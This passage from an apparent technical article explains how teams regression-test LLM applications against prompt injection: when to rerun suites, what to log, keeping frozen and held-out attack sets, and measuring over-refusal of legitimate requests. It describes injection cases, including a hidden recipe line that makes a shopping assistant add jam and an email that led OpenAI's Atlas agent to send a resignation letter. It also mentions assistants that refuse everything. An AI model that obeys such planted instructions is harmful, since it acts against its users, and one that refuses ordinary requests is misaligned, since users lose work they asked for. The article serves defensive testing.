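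Public benchmarks can fill gaps at the start, but model developers may have trained on them, a limitation Zang notes. Incidents alone are also a poor source of tests. Hill found that adding tests for known defects left the other gaps open.

### What triggers a run

Zhou's framework runs the suite automatically whenever the model or provider, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents or a large part of the document collection changes. It also reruns selected tests on the live system periodically, which could reveal a change the provider made without notice.

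Changes to tools and to the surrounding program also belong on the list. *Evaluating More with Less (2026)* names both among the changes that require repeated testing of agents. A new tool gives an attacker a new action to aim for. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, most of the successful attacks failed when they were moved to a different harness.

Retrieval needs its own test cases. If the test program inserts the attacker's page directly into the prompt, the test can't detect a change in ranking, even one that makes the live site retrieve such pages ten times as often. A few cases should place the page in a test copy of the document collection and let the application retrieve it.

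Running everything after every edit can be expensive, so Zhou suggests tiers of testing. A new provider might trigger the full suite and a red-team exercise, while a minor prompt edit might trigger only a subset. But it is hard to decide which edits are minor, since changing just one word, from "never" to "avoid", might weaken a warning. It is safer to run the full suite after any change to the defense text or its position, and a subset after edits elsewhere in the prompt.

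*Evaluating More with Less* compares fourteen ways to choose a subset of an agent's tests without running the agent. A team with stored attack results can instead choose the attacks that failed only when the defense was in place. In the invented suite of 300 attacks, 96 succeeded with the whole defense deleted and six with it in place, so there are at least 90 such attacks. They are the most likely to reveal a weaker warning on the same model, and the team would run less than a third of the suite.

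Because the team chose these attacks based on their earlier results, it needs to rerun both the original and the edited prompt against them. Otherwise, an edit that had no effect could look like a regression.

### What to save with each result

A verdict of "attack failed" is of little use a year later unless the team can tell what produced it. Leong had to stop relying on a striking result because the logs of the individual trials were missing. For each run, a team needs roughly the following:

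| Saved item | What the team can do with it |
|---|---|
| **Model name, settings and any fingerprint** | Separate a new model from a new configuration |
| **Full prompt as sent to the model** | Confirm that the defense text was intact |
| **Versions of the tools, harness and documents** | Rule out other changes |
| **Reply and every tool call** | Score the run again with a different oracle |
| **Oracle version and verdict** | Trace a jump in the ASR to the scoring |
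| **The attack's family, source and date** | Compare slices and choose held-out attacks |
| **Time of the run** | Look for drift |

Keeping full test records can conflict with privacy rules. Zhou recommends filling the test documents with invented names and record numbers and checking whether they appear where they shouldn't. This also lets the team keep the complete record of a test without storing any real person's data.

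### Who decides when the result is unclear

Zhou advises organizations to have different people build a feature and review its tests, and to write down in advance which results block a release or require further review. Zhou's framework sets no thresholds, so each team has to choose its own. Zang recommends naming an owner for prompt and model changes and requiring a security review for tool changes.

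Such rules matter most when a result is inconclusive, because the developer who wants to release the change has a reason to read it as a pass. After an inconclusive result, the cooking site's test program could run a fixed number of additional attacks on both versions. If the result is still inconclusive, someone who didn't write the change could decide whether to release it and record the reason.

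Holding the release is the cautious choice only while the old version still works. If the old model shuts down on Friday, holding the new one until Monday leaves the assistant out of service over the weekend. The team needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the warning. It could require users to confirm every change to the shopping list, or switch off that tool until the tests are finished.

### Testing legitimate requests

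An assistant that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so teams should include requests the assistant ought to carry out in every run of the suite and report the share completed next to the ASR. Zang's upgrade checklist includes the rate of false alarms on harmless queries and lists a rise or fall in the refusal rate as a warning sign.

Ordinary requests alone may be too easy to reveal a problem. A warning that makes the assistant suspicious of commands might have no effect on a summary of reviews but ruin the summary of a recipe. The cooking site's tests should also include users who do want jam on their list, recipes with notes addressed to "whoever is reading this", and an article about prompt injection that quotes a harmless example. If the assistant handles the reviews but fails on these, the defense is probably blocking words or actions that also occur in legitimate use.

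Some of the requests should run with an attack present. Scoring attack resistance and task completion separately shows when an assistant resists the attack but doesn't do what the user asked, such as when it notices the hidden line and then refuses to summarize the recipe.

Suppose a new warning lowers successful attacks from 6 to 1 out of 300, while completed legitimate requests fall from 190 to 142 out of 200. A team that measured only the attacks would release the warning. Testing legitimate requests also helps detect a model that has stopped working, since an application that answers everything with an apology will fail nearly all of them.

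### What testing tools provide

The testing software for this work is still incomplete. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment (2026)* notes that general frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in way to check a sequence of actions or an output that varies between runs. It calls for checks on the distribution of results over repeated runs, reliable replay of recorded runs, and simulated tools that also reproduce how a tool's description influences the model.

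Promptfoo covers part of this. Zang's sample configuration sends the same prompt and test cases to an old and a new model. The cases are one harmless question, two injections hidden in documents and one direct attack. The checks include searching the reply for a phrase, running a few lines of Python on the tool calls, and having a model judge the reply. A team can adapt the configuration to its own application fairly quickly.

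The sample doesn't repeat any test or calculate whether the two models differ by more than chance. One of its checks also fails any reply that contains the attacker's code word, so a model that quoted the word to warn the user would count as hijacked.

Zang's main example shows why the number of attacks matters. When a customer moved an agent from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, its resistance to injection fell from 94% to 71%. The article doesn't give the number of attacks. With 100 attacks on each model, a drop that large would be very unlikely to be due to chance. With 17, the same percentages would mean that the agent resisted 16 attacks before the move and 12 after, and equally resistant models would show a drop at least that large about 9% of the time. The customer then added an output classifier, tightened the rules for tools and rewrote the system prompt, so the example can't show how much the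 new wording helped.

Two other open-source tools focus more on finding weaknesses. Nvidia's garak runs a library of attacks against a model, and Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for programming attacks, including multi-turn ones. Either can supply candidate attacks for a suite. The team still has to define its own harms, because no general tool includes checks specific to the team's application, such as whether an attack added jam to a shopping list.

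Vendors can discontinue testing products as well as models. OpenAI scheduled its hosted Evals service to shut down on November 30, 2026, and directed users to Promptfoo. It set the same end date for its service for storing reusable prompts and advised users to move the text into their application's code. Teams that keep their attacks, results and defense text in their own files can change tools without losing their test history.

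### Keeping a core and adding new attacks

Zhou calls the regression suite "frozen" but also adds attacks that red teams find. Doing both with a single set makes the ASR hard to compare over time. Suppose six of the cooking site's 300 attacks succeed, and the team adds 20 new ones that all succeed against the current version. The ASR rises from 2.0% to 8.1%, although the application hasn't changed.

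A team can avoid this by keeping a core set of attacks fixed for, say, a year and putting new attacks in a separate, rotating set. At the end of the year, it builds a new core from both sets and runs the current application on the old and new cores. Comparing the two results shows how much of any jump in the ASR comes from the change in attacks.

Results from the rotating set need a similar link, because each batch contains different attacks and selection bias favors the next version. The team should run each batch on two consecutive model versions while both are available.

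The team should also keep a private held-out set of attacks that no person or AI coding assistant editing the warning sees. In Kim's data, 43% of the commits listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author. If the held-out attacks are in the same repository as the prompt, an assistant could read them while rewriting the warning. If the team studies a successful held-out attack to fix the problem, it should move that attack to the rotating set and reserve a new one.

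### Retiring attacks and changing the oracle

Running attacks that fail on every version costs money, but the team should retire one only if it also fails with the defense off. If it succeeds with the defense off, it is still a useful test of the defense.

An attack also has to fail enough times before a team retires it from the regular suite. One that works on 10% of runs has a 53% chance of failing six times in a row. Ruling out a 10% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level takes 29 failures in a row. Even then, the next model may be less resistant, as Opus 4.8 was compared with Opus 4.7. Teams that move such attacks to an archive, and run it only when the model changes, avoid most of the runs and can still detect a drop in resistance.

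Removing attacks also changes the ASR. If the cooking site archives 120 of its 300 core attacks and the same six still succeed, the rate rises from 2.0% to 3.3%. The team should make such changes only when it builds a new core, and should recalculate the older results on the remaining attacks.

A team that changes its oracle also needs to rescore the old version's saved runs. Suppose the site replaces its search for "jam" with a check for any product from the same maker. The new check finds 10 successful attacks in the old version's saved runs, where the old check found 6, and it finds 11 in the new version's runs. The proper comparison is 11 with 10. Comparing 11 with 6 would wrongly suggest that attacks now succeed almost twice as often. Anthropic likewise gave a new figure for Opus 4.8 after changing its evaluation of malicious coding requests.

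The team can rescore old runs only if it saved the complete shopping lists. If it saved only "jam: no" for each run, it has to run the old version again, which may no longer be possible.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

A model provider can renew its defenses in ways that an application team can't. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click, type and read pages on a user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, as it later did with GPT-Red.

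Before settling on an attack, this attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the trace to revise the draft and can repeat this several times. Outsiders don't see the agent's reasoning, which gives the internal attacker an advantage. In one example, it wrote an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

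When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent's model to resist it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. The company also uses the attack traces to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. It can imitate attacks seen in real use and put them through the same process. By December 2025, one round had produced a new model, which OpenAI released to all Atlas users.

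An application team can copy the search for attacks and the changes to instructions and safeguards, but a team that rents a closed model usually can't retrain the model against each new attack. It also has less information, since it may see only the agent's replies and tool calls.

The article gives no success rates before and after a patch, so readers can't tell how much a round of this process helps. It also doesn't mention rerunning older attacks on the new model. Training that concentrates on current failures could weaken resistance to attacks the previous model handled well, and rerunning a frozen core of earlier attacks would show whether it had.
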